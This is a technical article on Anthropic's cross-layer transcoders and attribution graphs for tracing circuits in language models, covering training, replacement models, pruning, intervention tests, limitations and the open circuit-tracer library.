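In a three-layer model, a feature at layer 1 writes to all three MLP outputs, a feature at layer 2 writes to the last two, and a feature at layer 3 writes only to its own. If layers 2 and 3 only amplify something layer 1 computed, the layer 1 feature can supply that amplification, so the later layers don't need features that repeat it.

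Training adjusts all the features together to minimise the sum of two losses. The first is the reconstruction error, summed over the $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2$$

The second is a sparsity penalty, summed over the layers and the $N$ features in each:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

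The vector $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ joins all of the feature's decoder vectors end to end. Its norm times the activation measures how much the feature writes in total. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $c$ sets how quickly it levels off.

The tanh function is almost linear near zero and flattens out at 1. With $c = 4$, the value Anthropic recommended for SAEs in January 2025, a feature that writes a total of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.38, one that writes 1 gets 0.999, and one that writes 10 gets almost exactly 1. The total penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features. The older L1 penalty is ten times as large for a feature that writes 10 as for one that writes 1, which pushes the network to understate its strong activations, a problem called shrinkage.

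Because tanh never exceeds 1, a feature that writes to nine layers incurs a penalty of at most $\lambda$, while nine repeated per-layer features doing the same job can incur up to $9\lambda$. Training therefore favours merging a chain of repeated features into one wherever one can do the work, even if the original model does it in several steps. Much of the later doubt about CLTs stems from this.

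### Borrowed parts

The basic idea of the transcoder came from the 2024 work, to which Anthropic's own staff had contributed the January sketch. JumpReLU came from outside. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced it to SAEs at Google DeepMind. Nanda is the last author of that paper, as he is of the transcoder paper. They in turn took the function from a 2019 paper by Erichson and colleagues. It has a threshold $\theta$ for each feature:

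$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature's input is 3 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference. ReLU passes on the 0.3, so the feature is slightly active on unrelated tokens. Subtracting 0.3 from every input would fix this, but it would also reduce the 3 to 2.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 changes the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 3 unchanged.

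The threshold $\theta$ is hard to train. A tiny change in $\theta$ usually changes no feature's activation on a given token, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training never moves the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because a few tokens always lie close to the threshold, and they estimated the gradient from those tokens alone. Training then raises the threshold when the activations near it improve the reconstruction by less than the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ they add, and lowers it when they improve it by more. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, the team's SAEs reconstructed at least as accurately as the best alternatives at the same sparsity.

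In February 2024, Anthropic had reported trying the tanh penalty on SAEs, following a 2008 paper by Hurley and Rickard. It improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret, and many more of them fired very often, some on over 10% of tokens. The team could not correct this and set the idea aside. By January 2025, Anthropic had combined the penalty with JumpReLU in a recipe it published as a starting point for external groups. Anthropic credited Rajamanoharan and colleagues but made two main changes to their method. It replaced their penalty, which counts active features directly, with tanh, and it let the estimated gradient train all of the network's weights as well as the thresholds. It also added a small penalty on features that don't fire, which reduces the number that die during training.

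According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had published the recipe without sample code or benchmarks, and outside researchers made little use of it at first. The post announced that SAELens, a widely used open library for training SAEs, now supported the method.

Anthropic's main contribution was the set of decoders that lets one feature write to many layers, which it had developed from the crosscoder. Others had similar ideas, since Lindsey and colleagues mention forthcoming work by Baskaran and Sklar on sparse networks that span several layers. The first difference that Ameisen and colleagues list between their work and that of Dunefsky and colleagues and the Fudan group is that their method absorbs redundant features. The others concern how they build, prune and display the graphs.

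### The training runs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on 18L, an 18-layer transformer that Anthropic built for research, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
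| L0 | 88 | 235 |

The smallest runs had 300,000 features on both models. L0 here counts active features across the whole model, so on an average token, 88 of 10 million features replace all 17 MLP layers of 18L (its first layer has no MLP). The GPT-2 small transcoders of 2024 needed perhaps a few dozen active features for a single layer.

The error for Haiku is nearly twice as large, even with three times as many features and more of them active. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but it is the more capable model and presumably has more to represent. Ameisen and colleagues also chose how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early experiments suggested that this gave readable graphs. For Haiku, they had to strengthen the sparsity penalty as the CLT grew to keep L0 from rising. On both models, larger CLTs reconstructed better, and their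 features scored higher on two automated interpretability tests judged by a language model.

### Running the model without its MLP layers

A reconstruction error for each layer does not show how well the CLT could do the model's job. To find that out, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for the CLT. The replacement model runs like the original, with two changes:

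1. At the input to each MLP layer, the CLT computes the activations of that layer's features.
2. At the output of the layer, the sum of everything that those features and all earlier ones write to it replaces the MLP's own output.

The attention heads compute their own patterns as usual. This makes the test hard, because errors build up. The CLT learned from the original model's residual streams, but after the first replaced layer it receives a stream slightly altered by its own errors, and every later layer adds more errors.

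For the largest CLT on 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. This share rose with the size of the CLT and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues sampled short passages at random from the Pile, an open collection of text, excluding its books, and kept only those where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with a confidence below 80%. The confidence limit removes tokens that almost any model would get right, such as the end of a common word, which would have raised the score. In one of the remaining prompts, which reads like a patent, the next word after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" is "coupled".

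The test prompts were harder than ordinary text, on which agreement would probably be higher. Still, the replacement model gave a different answer on half of the moderately difficult tokens that the original model got right. The 50% applies to 18L, not to Haiku, whose CLT had a much larger reconstruction error. It also can't be compared directly with the 2024 test of twelve PLTs in GPT-2 small, which measured loss rather than matching answers. Ameisen and colleagues did not treat the replacement model as an adequate copy, and for their graphs they corrected its errors separately for each prompt.

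### What it would cost someone else

Writing to all later layers is expensive. In a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 2 2B, features at the first layer need 26 blocks of decoder weights, features at the second need 25, and so on down to one:

$$26 + 25 + \dots + 1 = \frac{26 \times 27}{2} = 351$$

PLTs need 26 decoder blocks. With the same number of features, a CLT therefore has 13.5 times as many decoder weights. Each design also has 26 encoder blocks, so the CLT has 377 blocks in total, a little over seven times the PLTs' 52.

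Ameisen and colleagues estimated what it would take to train CLTs on Google's open Gemma 2 models, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Nvidia H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

A rough calculation comes close to the first published figure. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. A CLT with two million features spread evenly over those layers has about 67 billion weights, some 25 times as many as the model itself. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a billion tokens need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

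These estimates mattered because outsiders could not examine Anthropic's own CLTs. Haiku and 18L are closed models, and Anthropic did not release its training software, though it did publish implementation advice, pseudocode for pruning, and the code of its graph viewer. By these estimates, a university group with one server of eight H100s could train a CLT for a 2-billion-parameter model in a little over a day, and one for a 9-billion-parameter model in about 20 days.

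Researchers outside Anthropic found training CLTs harder than Anthropic's estimates suggested. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, using 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. Anthropic's estimates would predict about 20, so they look like a lower bound for a well-tuned system. Storage was another obstacle, since the model's activations for that run would have filled about 20 terabytes before compression. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained on about 200 million tokens and had to give its Llama CLT fewer features than its others because GPU memory was limited.

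Ameisen and colleagues also listed efficiency improvements that they had not tried. Most decoder weights do nothing on a given token because their features are inactive. Software that skips these weights could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 13 in a 26-layer model. Draye and colleagues later built a version of this into CLT-Forge, which switches to the faster method once the features are sparse enough. Ameisen and colleagues also suggested having all features share one linear map from each layer to each later one, so that a feature would not need its own decoder vector for every layer.

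### Whether the extra decoders were necessary

Ameisen and colleagues wrote that PLTs "or even MLP neurons" could replace the CLT without other changes to the method, which would still give useful insights. They expected someone to find a better design than the CLT, and a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic interpretability team's publication site, proposed an alternative to transcoders.

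In Ameisen and colleagues' own tests, CLTs did better than PLTs with the same number of features on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability. Both did much better than the baseline, which was the model's neurons with every activation below a threshold set to zero, since strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. But a CLT feature takes more compute to train than a PLT feature. With equal training compute, the CLT was better on some measures and about equal on others. Its clearest advantage was in the graphs, where paths were shorter and less was left unexplained.

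Anthropic justified the compute needed to train a CLT by arguing that a laboratory studying one model for months can use the same CLT in many investigations. That argument is weaker for an outside group with a few GPUs that moves to a new model every few months, and in the summer of 2025 several organisations tested for themselves whether CLTs were worth training. The suggestion about raw neurons received less attention at the time. In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", made a stronger version of it.

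## March 2025: attribution graphs step by step

The replacement model's predictions differed from 18L's on half of the moderately hard test prompts, so a circuit traced through the replacement model could easily be one that 18L does not use. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a corrected copy of it for each prompt they studied and traced the circuit through that copy. The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt's tokens lead, through features, to the prediction of the next token.

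Anthropic kept the core of the tracing method from Dunefsky and colleagues. It added cross-layer features, nodes for the transcoder's errors, pruning based on the whole graph instead of one step at a time, and a better interface for reading the graphs.

The worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably has to build the acronym from the initials.

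### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues call the corrected copy the local replacement model, and they build it in three steps:

1. They swap the MLP layers for the CLT, as in the ordinary replacement model.
2. They run the original model once on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which each layer rescales the residual stream). The copy uses these recorded values.
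3. At every layer and token position, they add an error term, which is the difference between what the MLP layer wrote on this prompt and what the CLT wrote.

Suppose the MLP layer wrote 10 along some direction and the CLT supplies 8. The error term is then a constant 2, so the next layer receives exactly the same residual stream as in the original model. Errors therefore can't build up from layer to layer, and the final logits match the original's.

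This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the copy works the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, such as a straight line that touches a curve at one point and moves away from it on either side. If someone changes a feature in the copy, the error term stays at 2, even if the CLT's true error would have changed. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the copy and the original respond to such changes.

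Because attention and normalisation are now constants, features affect one another's inputs linearly, and the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The copy is therefore a large but simple network whose inputs are the prompt's tokens and whose neurons are the features active on them. The largest CLT for 18L has about 88 active features per token, so the acronym prompt, with about eight tokens, should activate roughly 700 of its 10 million features.

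### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one feature that is active at one token position. A feature that fires on two tokens has two nodes.
- An error node stands for the error term at one layer and position.
- An output node stands for one candidate next token. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper on the open library that implements the method, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) include the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.

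Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method does not explain where the error comes from.

The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times the strength of the connection between them:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\text{dec},s}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W^{\ell_t}_{\text{enc},t}$$

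Here $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are the source's layer and token position, and $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are the target's. The sum runs over the layers where the source writes before the target reads. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's position.

The triangle means that Ameisen and colleagues compute these derivatives with stop-gradients, which make the software treat a quantity as a constant. They put stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. Without stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, an edge would also include effects that pass through later MLP layers, which the graph already represents as separate steps through other features.

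The only routes left from source to target go along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads. A route can combine several of these steps, and $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the sum over all routes.

If both features are on the same token and no attention head is involved, the formula is close to that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Suppose a feature at layer 3 has an activation of 2, and a feature at layer 6 reads from the same token. The layer 3 feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5 before layer 6 reads the stream. If these three decoder vectors have dot products of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with the later feature's encoder vector, then, ignoring normalisation, the connection strength is 0.6 and the edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A per-layer transcoder feature would have only the first decoder vector.

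Computing each edge separately would be slow, so Ameisen and colleagues compute all the edges into one target at a time. They run a backward pass from the target's encoder vector, which gives the target's sensitivity to every earlier point in the residual stream. The dot product of each source's output vector with the sensitivities at the points where it writes gives the edge from that source. The full graph needs one backward pass for each active feature and output node. For long prompts, they start from the output and always expand the node that currently seems to matter most, so they can stop before building the whole graph.

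The edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation $h_t$, which is its value before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Adding error nodes makes the 2024 method's approximate sum exact and lets a reader see how much of a feature's input the method fails to explain.

The edges do not show why an attention head attended to a particular token. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic described this as a major missing piece.

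### Influence through the whole graph

The attribution graph for a 30-token prompt with 88 active features per token has 2,640 feature nodes and more than a million possible edges. To find the part worth reading, Ameisen and colleagues need to know how much each node affects the output, both directly and through other nodes.

They take the absolute value of every edge and then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. The entry of the resulting matrix $A$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ does the same for three steps, and the total influence of each node on every other is

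$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop and the series ends after the longest path. The formula on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion.

For example, in a small made-up graph, feature F gets 0.75 of its input from token 1 and 0.25 from an error node. The output gets 0.6 of its input from F, 0.2 from token 2 and 0.2 from another error node.

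| Source | Path to the output | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | through F | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| Token 2 | direct | 0.20 |
| Error node at F | through F | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| Error node at the output | direct | 0.20 |

The two tokens have a combined influence of 0.65, and the two error nodes have a combined influence of 0.35. These add up to 1 because every path, followed backwards, ends at either a token or an error node.

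The share that traces back to tokens, 0.65 here, is the graph's replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues also use a more lenient measure, the completeness score, which averages the share of each node's input that does not come directly from errors, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the toy graph, the output has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and F has a share of 0.75 and a weight of 0.6, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.78.

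Because influence is computed from absolute values, a feature that pushes strongly against the predicted token counts as much as one that pushes equally strongly for it. Influence therefore measures how much a node is involved, and the signs of the original edges show which way it pushes.

### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs compared

Ameisen and colleagues published example graphs for the same prompts using a CLT and a PLT with 10 million features each. The path lengths below come from the Copenhagen prompt, and the scores come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone".

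| | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from tokens to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the two kinds of transcoder explain about the same share of each node's input. The replacement scores differ widely because the unexplained share compounds along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at each step, 0.8² = 64% of the influence reaches a token along a two-step path. If 78% is explained at each step, 0.78⁴ = 37% reaches a token along a four-step path. Shorter paths could therefore account for most of the CLT's advantage, although this rough calculation combines figures from two different prompts.

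These are single prompts, chosen as illustrations. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 short passages of ordinary text and found that the biggest gain came from switching from PLTs to CLTs. Adding more features also helped, but by less each time.

Other groups have since used the scores for their own transcoders, but their figures are not directly comparable. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which are much smaller than Haiku. The score also depends on how many units the graph may use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a graph built from all the neurons of the full MLP layers has a replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves no error. Such a graph would be far too large to read, so a high score is informative only together with the number of active units.

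### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph's nodes first, then its edges. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then recompute the influences in the smaller graph and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. In the toy graph, the edge from token 1 to F scores 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

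Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Unlike the greedy path search of 2024, it can keep a node with many weak routes to the output, because it sums the node's influence over all of them.

The thresholds are a compromise, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary. They show its effect on a graph for another invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, with pruned nodes counted as errors:

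| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it much easier to read but reduces the completeness score by a third. Many prompts are harder than this one, and a graph pruned with the default settings often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

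### Supernodes and the acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for reading graphs of that size. Clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs, text that activates the feature, and the tokens it makes more likely. The researcher then labels the features. An automated system sometimes suggested a label, but the team generally found human labels more reliable.

Several features often do the same job on a prompt. In the acronym example, three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to the word in different spellings or contexts. On this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group them by hand into a supernode. They compute edges between supernodes from the edges between the members, giving more weight to members that get more of their input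 from outside their own group.

With the features grouped, the graph for "DAG" has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group":

1. Features for each word, such as "Digital", activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. Attention heads carry the information from the word to the end of the prompt. The labels for these features are "say D_", "say _A" and so on, with an underscore for any letter.
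2. These features activate others that promote longer pieces, such as "say DA_", and finally "say DAG".
3. The "say DAG" features raise the score of the token "DAG".

Each group also has a direct edge to the output. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also have positive edges to the output. The word "National" has almost no influence, although its initial is already in the prompt and the model must continue after it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mostly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph doesn't show.

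Grouping features into supernodes by hand takes time and depends on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also put some features with mixed meanings into supernodes. For example, in a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

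Researchers need supernodes partly because of feature splitting, in which a sparse network learns several narrow features where a person would expect one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", looked for a feature that was active on all of them, and found none. Larger CLTs reconstruct the model better, but their features seemed to be even more specific, which leaves researchers with more features to group.

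Labels can be wrong too. In graphs of Haiku adding two-digit numbers, the team could check every feature against all 10,000 possible addition problems, and they found that they had mislabelled several after looking only at examples of text. They had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Most other subjects have no complete list of inputs to check a label against.

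### Testing a graph by intervening

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about the original model. They test a hypothesis by changing the activation of a feature or supernode in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Cross-layer features make this harder, because adding a feature's decoder vectors to the residual stream at every layer it writes to can count the same effect twice. For example, if a feature at layer 1 writes to the outputs of layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 3 may be a consequence of the change at layer 2 in the original model. Adding the layer 2 vector would then already produce the layer 3 change.

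Their solution is constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute what the MLPs in that range should output after the change, and fix the outputs at those values. Later layers then run as usual, except that attention patterns stay at their original values. Because the outputs within the range are fixed, the change can't cause further effects there.

The choice of range therefore affects the result. The "Analytics" features act on the output mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layers 13 and above. If the range includes all of those layers, the patch blocks the effects it should be testing. For each supernode in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that suppressed the output most.

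The researchers then set each feature in a supernode to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the activity of the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced "say DA_", as the graph predicts. The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt has one path for the sport and another for the player. Suppressing either path strongly affected the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

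Some of this agreement is built in, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed linear calculation that the experiment largely repeats. If the range of layers ends where the second feature reads, the calculation and the experiment are guaranteed to agree. When a graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a token, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically. The real test is whether the effect reaches C and the token.

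Another weakness is that Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their value to change a prediction, because setting them to zero had too little effect. Setting the single "say _A" feature to −1 times its value barely affected the output, while setting it to −5 times had a noticeable effect. They suspect that an intervention captures the mechanism only in part, even when features play the role shown in the graph.

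### How well influence predicts effects

The experiments above each test a hypothesis the researchers chose. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to measure how trustworthy the graphs are in general.

On 20 prompts, Anthropic's researchers removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence score predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports pruning by influence, since influence picks out features that matter in the original model.

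They then did the same for pairs of features. For each pair, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one, computed from the graph, with the change in the later feature's activation when they removed the earlier one. The Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of the two measures, averaged 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. The graph is therefore a good guide to which connections to examine, but it can still be wrong about a particular pair. Both measures ignore sign, so the test can't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes activation from suppression. Each intervention covered only the first few layers from where the feature reads, a range Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary.

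For a broader test, the researchers made the same small change in the local replacement model and the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that angle, even the best possible scaling leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so at this point the local replacement model gets the size of the change about right.

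The agreement then gets worse with each layer. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can become badly wrong, and both problems were somewhat worse for larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a larger residual stream increases the denominator, which limits the change, but in the copy the denominator is fixed. PLTs gave similar results. They did better one layer after the change, but the errors of the largest PLTs built up slightly faster over several layers.

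Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with their successful experiments on individual graphs. In those experiments, they usually changed whole supernodes by large amounts and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. The graphs also make much finer predictions about the effect of any feature at any layer on any other, and the evidence for those is weaker the further apart the two features are.

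### When the error nodes hold the answer

Error nodes show where the transcoder failed, but the researcher can't interpret them. On unusual text, error nodes can make up most of the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an office macro that searches for passwords, with the words scrambled and written in mixed upper and lower case. The model refuses. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph can't show which part of the request activated those features. The model may have decoded the word "passwords", reacted to the strange spelling or done something else.

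The CLT was trained on ordinary text, which probably included little like this, so it reconstructs the MLP layers poorly on such a prompt. This is a problem for safety research because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

Errors also vary by layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B, an open 36-layer model, keeping the number of active features the same in every layer. The CLT left about 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in GPT-2 small, where the first and last layers were the hardest. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the number of active features to differ between layers, some shifted to the middle layers, and the replacement and completeness scores rose.

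### Features that are missing because they are inactive

Some parts of a mechanism do not appear in the graph, even as errors. An edge is the source's activation times a weight, so an inactive feature has no outgoing edges, and the graph leaves it out. This keeps the graph small, but sometimes a feature's inactivity is an important part of the mechanism.

Haiku has features that promote replies such as "I can't answer that", and features for well-known people suppress these "can't answer" features. Suppose one of them receives +3 from the question format and −4 from a famous name. Its total input is −1, so its activation is zero. The model answers the question partly because this feature is inactive. The graph for that answer includes the famous name and the answer, but not the inactive "can't answer" feature.

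A researcher who already suspects such a feature can add it to the graph by hand. To find one without a guess, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one of the two. The "can't answer" features fire for Batkin, so the comparison reveals them. This works only if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. Another idea, which Ameisen and colleagues mention only as a possibility, is to look for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

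### Weights that hold across prompts

A CLT also has connections that hold on every input, like the input-invariant ones of Dunefsky and colleagues. For a source feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W^{s,\ell}_{\text{dec}},\; W^{t}_{\text{enc}} \Big\rangle$$

which is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors that the earlier feature writes in between. Multiplied by the source's activation, it gives the part of the edge that runs through the residual stream without involving attention.

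As in 2024, these weights were hard to interpret because even features that never fire together can have a strong connection. Ameisen and colleagues took a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games and listed its strongest virtual weights. Many of the features on the list had no clear relation to games. They also looked at the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. Such a weight probably has no effect on what the model does.

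To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{st}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. Suppose two earlier features each have a virtual weight of 0.5 to the game feature. The first scores 1 if its average activation, weighted by the game feature's activation, is 2 when the game feature is active, while the second scores 0 if it never fires on the same tokens. Many more of the game feature's connections made sense with this ranking.

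The correction has its own problems. Some pairs with tiny virtual weights rank highly only because the features often occur together, so the ranking partly reflects the text rather than the network's weights. It also misses suppression, for the same reason as the graphs do. If one feature reliably prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so their score is zero. The weights were clearest when Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on a narrow task. For two-digit addition, they could follow most connections from features that detect particular numbers to features that detect properties of the sum.

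## May 2025: the open circuit-tracer library and its home on Neuronpedia

When Ameisen and colleagues published their method in March 2025, other researchers had pseudocode and the graph viewer's code, but no public program that computed the graphs. On 29 May, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a Python library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia opened a web page that runs the library for visitors.

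According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as part of the Anthropic Fellows program, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, had led the 2023 study of the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Decode Research, where Johnny Lin leads Neuronpedia and Curt Tigges leads the science, built the web version. The graphs for Gemma 2 2B use transcoders from Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024. Nanda, who supervised the 2024 transcoder paper, is also the last author of the Gemma Scope paper.

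The Fellows program funds outside researchers to work full-time on AI safety with a mentor at Anthropic, which does not formally employ them. Anthropic launched it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, the first of whom were due to start in mid-March 2025. It hoped that every fellow would be first or joint first author of a paper, as Hanna and Piotrowski were. More than 200 people have since taken part, and over 35% of past fellows have gone on to work at Anthropic full-time. Anthropic's current page for applicants credits fellows with introducing the tracing method as well as open-sourcing it. That overstates their part, because Ameisen and colleagues published the method on 27 March, about two weeks after the first fellows were due to start.

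### What Anthropic released and what it kept

The release consisted of the library, the web interface, a notebook of worked examples, and support for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The fellows and their mentors trained the Llama transcoders themselves. They had already used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual features in both models, and they added some unanalysed graphs for others to study.

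Anthropic did not release Claude's weights or the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors to Neuronpedia can click through the Haiku graphs from Anthropic's papers in the same viewer as the Gemma graphs, but outsiders can't generate new Haiku graphs or repeat the interventions. They can only check whether the method finds similar things in other models.

The first release also lacked cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Anthropic's main addition to the method. It used per-layer transcoders (PLTs), and support for CLTs came later, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues confirm in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report from August 2025. Users of the first release should therefore have expected longer paths and more influence from error nodes, the problems Ameisen and colleagues found with PLTs in 18L. The Gemma Scope set on Neuronpedia has about 16,000 features per layer, or some 426,000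 over Gemma's 26 layers, compared with 30 million in the Haiku CLT.

### How the library works

Hanna and colleagues described the library in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. They divide work on feature circuits into four steps: training the sparse networks, finding a circuit, viewing and labelling it, and testing it by intervention. Several libraries already handled training, the most resource-intensive step, so circuit-tracer leaves it out and accepts transcoders from any source. Only one earlier library, feature-circuits, covered the other three steps, but it had no interactive way to label a graph. It also needed a dataset and a measure of success for each task, whereas circuit-tracer needs only a single prompt.

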